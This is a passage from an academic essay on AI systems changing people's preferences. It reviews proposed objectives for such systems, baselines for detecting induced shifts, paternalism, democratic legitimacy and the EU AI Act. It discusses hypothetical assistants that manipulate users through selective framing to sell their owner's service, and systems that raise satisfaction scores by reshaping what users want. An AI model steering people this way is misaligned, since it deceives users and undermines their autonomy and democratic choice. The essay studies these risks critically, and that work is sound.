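Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, which differ in which preferences the system uses to score each step. The last column of the table gives the best policy for Bob if he starts unconverted and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that moment | Convert him |
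| Final | Those he has at the end | Convert him |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that moment without the system | Do nothing |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Myopic | Those he has at that moment, ignoring all later steps | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that moment, provided that his preferences develop as they would have without the system | Do nothing |
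| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Do nothing |

The real-time and final objectives reward a system for changing people. The final objective is the more permissive because it leaves out the person's earlier views. A system with this objective would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because he would rate that step 100 afterwards, compared with 10 if the system had left him alone. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in training chatbots on human ratings, because an answer may already have influenced people by the time they rate it.

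The initial, natural shifts and privileged objectives each rely on a particular set of preferences, but satisfying those preferences can cause the person to lose them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that maximised his initial preferences would get him to write and keep him writing, even though he would by then score each further step at −10. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone.

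A myopic system cannot plan a long campaign of persuasion, but it can still use influence that works immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks at first but later leaves readers disillusioned. A system with a longer horizon would take the disillusionment into account, but it would also have more time to benefit from slow influence. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where the system can make one irreversible change to a person's preferences. They prove that if the change would raise her average satisfaction in the long run, a real-time system will make it, given a long enough horizon. Suppose Mira's satisfaction is 6 points a week and would be 7 after an assistant had steered her, but steering her subtracts 10 points once. The assistant will then steer her if it plans more than ten weeks ahead. If the weekly gain were smaller, it would still steer her, but only with a longer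 horizon.

The constrained and ParetoUD objectives avoid these problems by being very cautious. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The system then picks a permitted policy that it cannot improve by some of these preferences without making it worse by others. This allows a tutor or a therapy chatbot whose influence every version of the person would welcome. But unconverted Bob vetoes any conspiracy theories, so in his case the system can only do nothing. Versions of a person who will probably never exist also have a veto. If a reckless policy could turn Mira into someone who hated all advice, that possible Mira could block advice that the real Mira wanted.

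### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues reach their most important result for this question by changing the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

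These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change Diana's state just as they change his, so every objective in the table must give the same answer for both. A real-time system would nudge Diana and convert Bob, while a ParetoUD system would leave both alone. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. If they are right, no objective that uses only the formal structure can give the correct answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that might face either case would behave wrongly in one of them, whichever single objective it used.

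Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that some people will think the trainer should respect tired Diana's wishes. The argument still holds as long as some pair of cases with the same structure deserves different verdicts.

A better objection is that the model leaves out something important. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy, so Bob's and Diana's cases would differ in a complete description. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could ever get people to express everything relevant as scores.

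The objection does limit the result, because a formal rule could still distinguish Bob from Diana if it had more information than what people want and how their wants change. But someone has to choose that information. A designer might add whether the person's beliefs are true, whether her life meets her basic needs, whether the influence bypassed her judgement, or whether anyone treated her unjustly. Christman, Mele, Khader and Enoch disagree over these same options, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one option over another.

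Mira's histories E (selective framing) and F (accurate reasons) raise the same difficulty. A model that recorded only her preferences before and after could not distinguish them. A model that also represented framing and honest reasons as different actions could do so if the earlier Mira scored those actions differently, as she might. The distinction would then depend on her view of the method rather than on the change in what she wants.

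Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers about kidney patients varied between sessions. They suggest that developers could reweight a person's answers when she has legitimately changed her mind, and use methods that tolerate noise when her answers vary at random. But developers would first have to know which kind of change had occurred.

### What people would have wanted without the system

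A preference is AI-shaped if it would have been different without the influence of an AI system, so identifying one requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had always done nothing. On their definition, a policy influences someone if it changes the likely course of her preferences at all. This includes unintended side effects, and history F as well as history E. The definition can therefore be used to identify influence, but not to show that the influence was objectionable.

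*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and others, used a similar comparison in training, penalising a recommender for shifting simulated users away from the preferences they would "naturally" have had. In one set of tests, an unpenalised recommender scored higher than a penalised one by users' current preferences (7.49 against 5.28) but much lower by their initial preferences (−0.08 against 6.21). The unpenalised recommender had apparently satisfied users largely by changing their preferences. Judging the two by current satisfaction alone would therefore have favoured the one that was worse by users' initial preferences.

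It is hard to decide what counts as natural, because a recommender has to show people something. The 2022 paper used random recommendations as its baseline. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but criticise this way of doing it. A month of random videos might change people's tastes in ways that ordinary life would not. Carroll and colleagues have the same problem with clickbait. They treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

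The baseline becomes harder to find once most people use AI every day. Suppose researchers withheld the firm's assistant from a random half of Mira's town. The people without it would still talk to neighbours who used it, and would read news and visit shops that AI had influenced in other ways. The researchers could learn what this assistant added to the existing influence of AI, which might be enough for a complaint against the firm, but not what Mira would have wanted in a world without AI.

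*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Those who did so followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when someone leaves Facebook, but it does not show what the participants would have thought if Facebook had never existed, because they had already been users and presumably many of their friends still were.

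Researchers could instead compare people with earlier generations, or with the few who avoid AI altogether. But earlier generations lived through different wars, prices and fashions, and people who avoid AI probably differ from everyone else in other ways. Using the previous version of a system as the baseline would be more practical, but it would allow gradual drift. If each new version could shift people's preferences by up to two points on a 100-point scale, ten versions could shift them by twenty points without any version breaking the rule.

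Sometimes a person has no earlier preference to protect. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, argue that in some tasks the goal becomes definite only as the person works with the AI system. Someone designing a product might start out caring equally about quality and cost, then give quality more weight after seeing that the available options cost about the same. People who compose music or write papers may likewise discover their aims by reacting to drafts. We can still ask what a composer would have wanted if she had worked with a different assistant, or alone, but the answer might be another kind of music with no better claim to be what she really wanted.

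Even when a baseline exists, it may not deserve protection. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparison with no intervention works badly when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. If a woman learned as a child that she should go hungry so that her husband could eat, such a rule would protect her from an assistant's influence but also cut her off from its help. This is a serious problem if the rule is meant to set a standard for what she should want, but less so if it only measures how far an assistant has changed her, because change can be measured from an unjust starting point.

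### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin suggest relying on people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would change him as he wished, and one that kept his tastes as they were would fail him.

Ashton and Franklin also want recommenders to respect people's preferences about how their own preferences change, which the two had described in earlier work with colleagues as "preference-change preferences". If a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user's preferences, it could ask for her consent before showing her the item. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content and so helps them avoid some reactions. A recommender could also tell a user what it has inferred, for example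 that she likes 1970s musicals, and ask whether that fits the preferences she wants to have.

The comparison of Bob and Diana left out what preferences each of them wants to have. Diana, when tired, may hate the nudge but still want to become someone who exercises, while Bob, before his conversion, presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest extending it so that people can score changes from one set of preferences to another.

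But converted Bob might be glad that the system converted him, so a designer would still have to choose between the two Bobs. Ashton and Franklin hold that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. They admit that a recommender could try to change a person's meta-preferences first and then, with her approval, her other preferences. Nobody yet knows how easy this would be.

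This proposal needs meta-preferences that the system in question has not already shaped, though it does not need a world without AI. Adults could record theirs before they start using a new assistant, much as patients write advance directives. Mira might have written that she was happy for an assistant to change her mind by giving accurate reasons, but not by leaving things out. Her statement would separate E from F without anyone having to agree on a theory of manipulation. Children who grow up talking to AI systems would have no earlier period in which to record such preferences, and an old statement can hold people to preferences they no longer have. A person who at twenty forbade any assistant to make her more religious might sincerely want to lift the ban at forty, and the assistant may or may not have caused that change.

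Consent to each remark would also be hard to obtain, because the firm's assistant made hundreds of them and no single one changed Mira very much. The assistant could have asked her once whether she was willing to hear mostly about the drawbacks of the bus, but a firm that wanted to sell deliveries would have little reason to let it ask.

### The criteria of Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran think influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so they want to govern it. They find ParetoUD too conservative, because doing nothing always satisfies it and would often be its only recommendation. Under their approach, a system tries to improve a person's estimated well-being within five limits on how it may change her.

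Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of her preferences, which run from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Reflective endorsement requires that, at the end of the period, she would not think things should have gone differently. Neither criterion requires comparison with a world without AI, but thorough manipulation could satisfy both. Converted Bob might have a perfectly coherent outlook and approve of everything that led to it. Reflective endorsement therefore has the same weakness as the final objective.

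Bounded influence is the criterion that depends on a baseline. It limits the distance between the preferences the system would be expected to produce and those a baseline policy would be expected to produce, both at any one time and summed over the whole period.

Suppose Mira's preference for deliveries would have stayed at 40 on a 100-point scale, but the assistant raises it to 42, then 45, then 49 over three months. Its distances from 40 are 2, 5 and 9, which add up to 16. A limit of 15 on the sum would rule this out, and so would a limit of 6 on the distance at any one time. Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a bound on the speed of change, but as written it bounds how far her preference has moved in total. Her preference never rises by more than four points in a month, so a speed limit of 6 points a month would allow these changes.

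Their formula also compares expected preferences, which are averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If an assistant were equally likely to move a person thirty points towards deliveries or thirty points away, her expected preference would stay the same and the measured distance would be zero. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would solve this, but it would not distinguish E from F, because honest reasons may move Mira as far as selective framing does.

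Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, but suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. A tutor is a sensible comparison for a teaching system because people have long experience of what good tutors do, and the comparison does not require imagining a world without AI. But it sets a standard of good conduct rather than describing what the pupil would otherwise have wanted. It may also become less independent of AI if most tutors learn their methods from AI systems.

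Epistemic integrity is more promising for Mira's case. It requires that the system not be expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs her preferences rest on. It compares her beliefs with her own earlier ones, checking both against the evidence, so it would work even if everyone used AI. In E, Mira probably came to overestimate how often the buses ran late, although each remark she heard was true. In F, her beliefs became more accurate. The criterion would miss cases where the assistant changed only how much she cared about getting wet, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately exclude moral disagreements. A system could also meet the criterion while leaving a badly misinformed person no better informed.

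Finally, empowerment requires a system to keep a person's options open, including her ability to change her beliefs and values, when it is unsure what she wants. This would count against an assistant that made Mira less and less likely to consider going out. Applying this criterion requires a way to measure how open-minded someone is, which Kanwal and Tran do not supply. They present all five criteria as one possible set of normative choices.

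### Why preferences may be the wrong starting point

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers should not treat preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as health, honesty or beauty, but a preference alone does not show which ones. Without knowing these, one cannot reliably predict what someone would want in a new situation, or tell whether she would stand by her preference. A bus shelter might change Mira's mind about deliveries if she prefers them because she dislikes waiting in the rain, but it would not if she prefers them because she wants more time to paint.

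They also argue that some values have no common measure. A person choosing between a poor life in a democracy and a secure life without political freedom may neither prefer one nor consider them equal. A formal rule that assigns a number to every option would attribute to her a preference she does not have. An assistant that acted on these numbers could push her towards one life before she had made up her mind.

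Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, takes preferences as given, so it provides no rule for identifying those that AI has shaped. Tan and colleagues think developers can sometimes improve on people's stated preferences by working out what they would want with better information or more reflection. This helps more when someone has made a mistake than when her values have changed, since her later values need not be better informed than her earlier ones.

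One of Tan and colleagues' technical suggestions would avoid sorting preferences. A general assistant that earns rewards across many tasks has an incentive to talk its users into giving it easier instructions. They suggest building one that ranks two outcomes only if its users give the same instructions at the same times in both. It would have no preference between outcomes with different instructions, and so no reason to steer people from one instruction to another. They do not know how to build this at scale, and such an assistant might still change people by accident.

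Tan and colleagues mainly propose aligning assistants with the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would allow for uncertainty about what a person wants, and would leave hard choices to her while helping her make them well. It would let her values grow without manipulating her. Tan and colleagues point out that developers already do something similar when they ask people to rate whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. These ratings measure how well the answer meets a standard, and often reveal little about what the rater personally wants.

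This does not supply the missing rule, because someone still has to decide which ways of changing a person count as manipulation. But people often apply such standards without a formula, as courts do when they ask whether a doctor took reasonable care. One standard that would be fairly easy to state is that an assistant should not choose which facts to mention in order to sell its owner's service. The firm's assistant in E would fail this standard whether or not it changed Mira's mind. The standard applies only to the firm's conduct, however, so the council would still have to decide what to do with Mira's answer on its form.

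## Whether preferences can be discounted without paternalism or loss of political equality

Suppose the delivery firm gives the council records confirming that the firm's assistant steered Mira by selective framing, as in history E. She has now marked "deliveries" on the council's form. Even if everyone agrees that her preference has a bad history, it isn't obvious what the council may do about it. The council might have less freedom to interfere in Mira's own affairs than to decide how her answer affects her neighbours.

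### Overriding a preference that is not the person's own

Imagine that Mira pays for a year of deliveries in advance and a council officer cancels the order for her own good. This looks like plain paternalism. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a possible defence in *Harm to Self* (1986). He thought soft paternalism, which restricts only choices that are not substantially voluntary, was hardly paternalism at all, because it protects people from something other than their own will. Applied to Mira's preference, the argument would be:

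1. Paternalism is objectionable because it overrides a person's own choice.
2. A choice is not a person's own if it rests on a preference that is not her own.
3. Because of the assistant's steering, Mira's preference for deliveries is not her own.
4. Cancelling her order is therefore not objectionable as paternalism.

Step 2 is doubtful. A man whose grandmother gave him a craving for sweets can still decide for himself whether to eat a slice of cake. Feinberg thought manipulation makes a choice less voluntary, so he could say that Mira's order was not fully voluntary, but he thought hardly any choice is. He asked whether a choice was voluntary enough, and set a higher standard when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse. By that standard, Mira's grocery order should probably stand. If the assistant had steered her into selling her house to the assistant's owner, the state would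 have a good case for delaying the sale while someone explained to her what had happened.

The argument also leaves open whose preference should replace Mira's. Even if the preference for deliveries is not her own, a preference for the bus might not be either. An officer who cancels her order acts on his own view of what is good for her, as a hard paternalist would. Enoch similarly concedes that injustice can weaken a reason against interfering without supplying a reason to interfere.

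### Mistakes, power and disrespect

In practice, the council would rarely have records as good as the firm's, and a test that seems fairly accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that an assistant has induced the preferences of 100 of the town's 1,000 residents, and that the council's test detects 80 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 900. The test would flag 170 people, 90 of them wrongly. If the assistant had induced only 20 residents' preferences, the same test would flag 114 people, 98 of them wrongly.

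Goodin is more optimistic about officials. He argues that people judge their own interests badly when their preferences have adapted, when they face small risks, and when the consequences are far off. He thinks public officials do not share these weaknesses. They don't need to console themselves for what someone else has lost, they plan from statistics instead of assuming they will escape harm, and voters can remove them if they do the job badly.

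This is plausible for pensions and road safety, but less so for Mira. The council closed the bus line and saves money if nobody misses it, so its officers have a stake in whether they believe her. They can use statistics to estimate how residents tend to fare without a bus, but not to determine whether a particular resident's answer is her own. The threat of losing an election also protects a handful of people much less than it protects a majority.

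Goodin's discussion of smoking offers a better basis for intervention. A smoker's repeated attempts to quit are stronger evidence of what he wants than his daily purchases are, so an official who makes cigarettes harder to buy can appeal to those attempts. Mira has never tried to give up deliveries, so an official could not justify restricting them in the same way.

Any mistakes are also likely to fall more heavily on people who depend on the council, such as tenants and patients, because it knows the most about them. A wealthy resident may dislike buses only because his parents taught him that they were for poor people, but he drives, so no official has a reason to look into it. A rule that discounted adapted preferences would make this worse, because people with few options have the most to adapt to. After losing a service, they could also be denied a say over it because they had learned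 to live without it.

An accurate diagnosis may still be disrespectful. Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that paternalism involves a negative judgement about someone's ability to run her own life, and is wrong partly for that reason. One could reply that the council is criticising the firm rather than Mira, since even a careful person can go wrong if her information is one-sided. That seems a good reason to think that telling Mira about the records is not insulting. But if the council told her and then cancelled the order anyway, it would also be judging that she could not be trusted to use the information.

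### Laundering preferences

Mira's answer on the form differs from her grocery order because it helps decide whether her neighbours have a bus. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, thinks consumers may choose as they please to the extent that their choices affect only themselves. Citizens also choose for other people, who may legitimately object if defective preferences settle the matter.

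One way to meet this objection is to filter preferences. Goodin distinguishes filters on the output of a collective decision from filters on its input. An output filter, such as a right to religious worship, rules out certain results however many people want them. An input filter leaves all the options open but excludes certain preferences from the count. Suppose half a town wants to humiliate a minority. A right would stop them from succeeding, but their wish would still affect how the remaining options were ranked. An input filter would give the wish no weight.

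Goodin calls the second method laundering, and argues that it can respect people's preferences because the reasons for it often come from those preferences. For example, a man may envy his neighbour and wish he didn't. A planner who ignored his envy would be following one of his preferences over another. People also launder their own preferences when they decide things together. A resident might want her street closed to every car but hers, yet be embarrassed to propose this at a public meeting.

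Elster considers how a social choice theorist (someone who studies ways to combine individual rankings into a collective one) would respond. The theorist might agree that some preferences are undesirable, but say that the only alternative to adding up people's actual preferences is censorship, and that people who want power would misuse any institution set up to censor. Elster treats Goodin's self-censorship as one answer. Another comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wants public debate to change preferences so that there is less need to filter them. In a debate about the common good, people can't defend a scheme merely by saying that it suits them. They have to give reasons that others could accept, and over time they may come to care about those reasons.

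Elster sympathises with this view but warns that people who talk about the common good may come to believe what they say only because it is uncomfortable to say one thing and want another. Their new preferences would then come from dissonance reduction, and he does not think this tends to make preferences autonomous. In the Swedish experiments on altered survey answers, people who had to argue for an altered answer moved further towards it than people who only confirmed it. So debate may entrench a preference as well as improve it. Elster also worries that if politics demanded a lot of discussion, privileged people would do most of it, some of them because they wanted power.

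Self-censorship seems likely to work best on preferences that people would be ashamed to state. It would do little about Mira's preference for having groceries brought to her door, because there is nothing shameful about it. She could defend it at any meeting without noticing that the assistant had given her most of her arguments.

### Sunstein's case for not taking preferences as given

In *Preferences and Politics* (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a democratic government should not treat existing preferences as fixed. Laws influence what people want, partly because people tend to value a thing more once the law has made it theirs. A government that only satisfied existing preferences would be satisfying some that its own earlier decisions helped produce.

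*Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* (Ferejohn 1993) discusses a companion essay in which Sunstein lists three kinds of case where the government should override the preferences people express as consumers. In the first, these preferences conflict with what people have decided collectively, including their aspirations for justice. In the second, the preferences have adapted to unjust conditions or undue limits on what people can do. The third includes addiction, where choices that each seem worthwhile at the time make the person's life worse over the years.

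The collective cases are the easiest to defend. Residents who order deliveries all week may still vote to fund a bus because they want the town's teenagers to be able to get about. If the council follows the vote, it overrides the preferences they show as shoppers, but they have authorised it to do so. Adapted preferences are harder, because people who have stopped missing a service may not vote to restore it. The government would then have to act on its own judgement, or at least try to change people's minds.

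Porat, a legal scholar, argues in *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law* that governments should often improve social welfare by changing people's preferences, not only by satisfying existing ones. He identifies seven kinds of case in which the usual objections to deliberately changing preferences are weaker. A council that got its residents to enjoy cycling, for instance, might benefit them more than one that built the car parks they asked for. But the council would need to judge its success by something other than residents' satisfaction afterwards. Otherwise it would have the same incentive to change people as the satisfaction-maximising systems that Carroll and colleagues describe.

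Ferejohn describes a sceptical position, which he calls Burkean, that officials seldom know how a policy will change what people want and might be unwilling or unable to use such knowledge well if they had it. He replies that a Burkean need not trust markets or customs any more than governments, so this scepticism is not by itself a reason to leave preferences to markets and customs. If the council stays out, the delivery firm's assistant will still talk to Mira every day. However, the Burkean also worries about giving the power to shape preferences to an agency that can use force, whereas the firm cannot fine Mira for ignoring its advice, even though it can mislead her.

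*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* objects to a related proposal, the "libertarian paternalism" that Sunstein developed with the economist Richard Thaler, because it relies on highly idealised preferences. Such preferences cannot guide a real planner, but they could in principle justify intervention in a great many cases, since an official who wanted to interfere could nearly always claim that an ideally informed Mira would agree.

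### Why votes count whatever caused them

None of this gives officials a reason to discard ballots. Christiano argues that equal votes publicly express citizens' equal standing. If he is right, a citizen doesn't have to show that she formed her opinions in an acceptable way to be entitled to her vote.

In practice, officials could also abuse a test of where people's preferences came from. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, often by judging their answers much more harshly than white citizens' answers, until Congress suspended the tests in 1965. A test of preferences would leave officials even more discretion, because there would be no agreed answers to check.

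The law sometimes takes account of what caused a vote. Under Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983, a losing candidate can claim the seat by petition. If the court finds that the winner's side bribed or unduly influenced voters, it deducts one vote from the winner for each voter proved to have been affected. But the court is penalising a candidate who benefited from a specific offence, and it does not ask whether the voters would have agreed with him anyway. This rule would be difficult to extend to months of one-sided remarks about the weather.

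Discounting can also fail to restore the result that people would have reached without the influence. Suppose 520 residents vote for deliveries and 480 for the bus, but 30 of the 520 would have voted for the bus if the firm's assistant had not influenced them. The bus would then have won by 510 to 490. If the council removes the 30 affected votes, deliveries still win by 490 to 480. To reach 510 to 490, the council would also have to add 30 votes for the bus that nobody cast.

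Equality can also support controls on influence, as the 30 votes show. Every resident had one vote, but the firm, which had none, decided the election. Someone who cares about equal political power therefore has reason both to count Mira's vote and to object to what the firm did.

### Whether citizens know themselves well enough

A democracy's authority is supposed to rest on its citizens' endorsement, so it is a problem if they often don't know their own minds. Christman takes this problem seriously, citing psychological evidence that people credit themselves with their successes, blame circumstances for their failures and misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. Reflection can make things worse. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but, because he is married and devout, tells himself that he feels only a relative's concern.

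Christman's solution is to distinguish two reasons for letting people speak for themselves. A person has epistemic authority if she knows best what she values. She has normative authority if she is entitled to state her values whether or not she knows them best. Whether legitimacy requires epistemic or normative authority depends on the purpose of politics.

Christman traces to Hobbes the view that the state exists to coordinate its citizens' separate interests. These interests are there to be discovered, so if people are wrong about them, the state will promote the wrong things. On another view, which he traces to Locke, Rousseau and Kant, citizens have a moral relation to the state because its authority is a collective form of their own self-government. Its principles bind them only if they can accept those principles from their own outlook. Citizens in effect tell each other that they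 may be mistaken about their motives, but that "you always get to speak for yourself on such matters".

This view requires only modest self-knowledge. A citizen's values must connect with other things she believes, and she must not hold obviously contradictory positions without admitting it, though she may be torn or change her mind. She may be wrong about why she holds a position, so long as she takes responsibility for it once she has stated it. Mira can meet these conditions in history E. She is partly wrong to think she prefers deliveries because the buses were late, but she stands by her answer.

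Christman's argument is a good reason to let Mira speak, but it does not make her answer good evidence. A council that uses its forms to find out which residents can get to a clinic is using them in the Hobbesian way, and for that purpose her mistakes matter. The argument also applies better to discussion than to a simple poll. Christman remarks that in public debate "we are not merely counting votes", since people listen to each other and may reconsider, whereas Mira only ticked a box. If stating a position in public makes it people's own, a manipulator has an extra reason to get them to state the one he wants.

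### Preferences that nobody cast as a vote

Suppose the council stops sending out forms and instead pays an AI company to estimate what each resident wants, using data on her journeys, searches and shopping. The council then adds up the estimates. This would include people who never fill in forms or go to meetings. It might also reduce tactical answers. Elster points out that expressing a preference is an action, and that people sometimes do better by expressing a false one. Voting methods that always reward honesty are unattractive in other ways. But some residents would start to shop tactically once they learned that their shopping helped to decide the bus routes.

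The equal-status argument does not protect an estimate of people's preferences as it protects a vote, because an estimate is at most evidence of what they prefer and can be wrong. If the council finds that the system overestimates how much older people like deliveries, it can correct the figures without telling any of them that their say counts for less.

Christman's view counts against replacing votes with estimates, because he holds that promoting someone's interests while entirely bypassing her endorsement threatens the legitimacy of the result. Even a perfectly accurate estimate would leave Mira with no part in the decision. The council could use estimates to plan which options to offer, but if an estimate of her preference conflicts with her own answer, her answer should count. Letting her look up the estimate and object would not be enough, since most people would never check.

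Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want as citizens. In Goodin's example of taxes for roads and dams, everyone may try to avoid paying, yet they may all prefer everyone paying to nobody paying. A system that relied only on their behaviour would infer that they didn't want the roads. Similarly, Mira's grocery orders might show how she copes without a bus, but not whether she thinks the town ought to have one.

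The worst case is a system that both measures and shapes preferences. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to induce, intensify or narrow. People's choices are then not independent evidence of their welfare. If the delivery firm's assistant supplied the council's estimates, it could make those estimates more accurate by making residents more predictable. Its satisfaction figures would also improve as more residents came to want deliveries.

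The council could have a separate organisation do the measuring, as companies use outside auditors. This would remove one motive for steering residents and make false reporting harder. But even an honest surveyor who asked Mira what she wanted would record the preference the assistant had induced. To correct for that, the surveyor would have to know what she would have wanted without the assistant's influence, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

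Ruan proposes to evaluate AI by what it contributes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, treating preferences as only partial evidence. This would reduce the AI's reward for inducing convenient wants. But someone would first have to decide which capabilities matter, how to weigh one person's gains against another's, and what to compare the result with. Ruan accepts that these choices need a legitimate decision procedure, so people would still need a way to take part that the AI had not already shaped.

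### Four possible responses

A council that knows a preference has a bad history could do at least four things: discount the preference, tell the person how she came to have it and ask her again, restore the options she lacked, or restrict the influence at its source.

| Response | Accuracy | Respect for the person | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount the preference | Poor for individuals, and may not restore the original result | Low if it removes her say | High, since officials can drop inconvenient answers |
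| Return it and ask again | Uncertain, since the preference may survive disclosure | High, since she decides | Moderate, since the history may be slanted |
| Restore the options | Good if a lack of options caused the change, poor against steering | High, since she can use them or not | Low, though other residents may have to pay |
| Restrict the influence | Good for future preferences, but does not repair old ones | High for her, less so for the speaker | Moderate, since a government could target its critics |

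Discounting a preference is most defensible when it doesn't take away anyone's say. If the council is looking for residents who need medical help, it can give little weight to Mira's contentment and check whether people without cars are missing appointments. It would treat her answer as weak evidence but still count it in any vote about the bus.

The council could return the preference to Mira by showing her what the assistant had told her and what it had left out, along with the real punctuality figures for the buses, and then asking her again. This resembles Khader's method of talking to people about a suspect preference before trying to change anything. Mira's answer might not change, since telling participants about the slant did not help in the experiments with writing assistants, but she would learn more than they did. If she gives the same answer again, the council should accept it,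 or the second consultation would not be genuine.

Officials can also ask again to get the result they want. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after their government obtained guarantees on several of their concerns. Supporters could say that voters had new information, while critics complained that the government would have accepted only one answer. The council could reduce this suspicion by deciding in advance when it will ask again, and by asking everyone who used the assistant, including those who chose the bus.

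The council can restore options without deciding whose preferences are defective. It could run the bus for six months and let people choose whether to use it. This would be most useful in history B, where Mira stopped liking the town because she could no longer get there. It may help less in history E, where she may have had a bus throughout and the assistant could keep her from noticing anything good about it. A trial also costs money that other residents may want for something else. The council still has to choose which options to restore, since a library van might do as much for some people as a bus.

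### Restricting the influence at its source

The European Union's AI Act takes this last approach. Article 5 of the Act, which lists the forbidden uses of AI, bans an AI system from the market and from use if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
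- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation, and so distort people's behaviour in a similarly harmful way. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the provisions on fines since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans also cover public authorities, so the council could not lawfully use such a system on its residents.

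The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and leaves people able to decide for themselves. It also says a system can be manipulative even if nobody intended it, for example if it learned the techniques in training. This is relevant to history E, where the firm's engineers may only have told the assistant to increase orders.

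Even so, the Act probably does not cover what happened to Mira. Selective framing might count as a manipulative technique, and it plausibly made her less able to reach an informed decision. She ordered deliveries that she would not otherwise have ordered. But duller afternoons are unlikely to amount to significant harm. The case would be stronger if she had stopped seeing her doctor because she dreaded the bus, and the Act's preamble allows for harms that build up over time.

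The Act is also mainly about behaviour. If the assistant had changed what Mira wanted but she had not yet ordered anything or filled in the form, she would have taken no decision for the main ban to apply to. While the Act was still a draft, Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and two colleagues argued in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022) that its concept of manipulation should include changes to preferences, and that it should recognise harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion. The draft covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The final text is broader, but it still refers to distorted behaviour and not to changed preferences.

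Adding preferences would let a regulator act before a change in what people want affects what they do. The regulator could compare randomly chosen groups of users, as researchers do, and fine the firm if its assistant shifted their preferences by forbidden means. It would not have to prove that the assistant had changed Mira in particular. But the rule would have to depend on those means and not just on the size of the shift, because a ban on changing preferences would also forbid the honest persuasion in history F, most teaching and nearly all political argument.

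A government might also call its opponents' arguments manipulative. Rules about methods of persuasion are somewhat safer than rules about which preferences people should end up with, especially if they bind the government's own systems and an independent court can review them. For example, a rule might require an assistant that advises on a public vote to disclose who pays for it and to give the main considerations on each side. Someone would have to decide which considerations were the main ones, but could do so in public before the vote and without examining Mira's mind.
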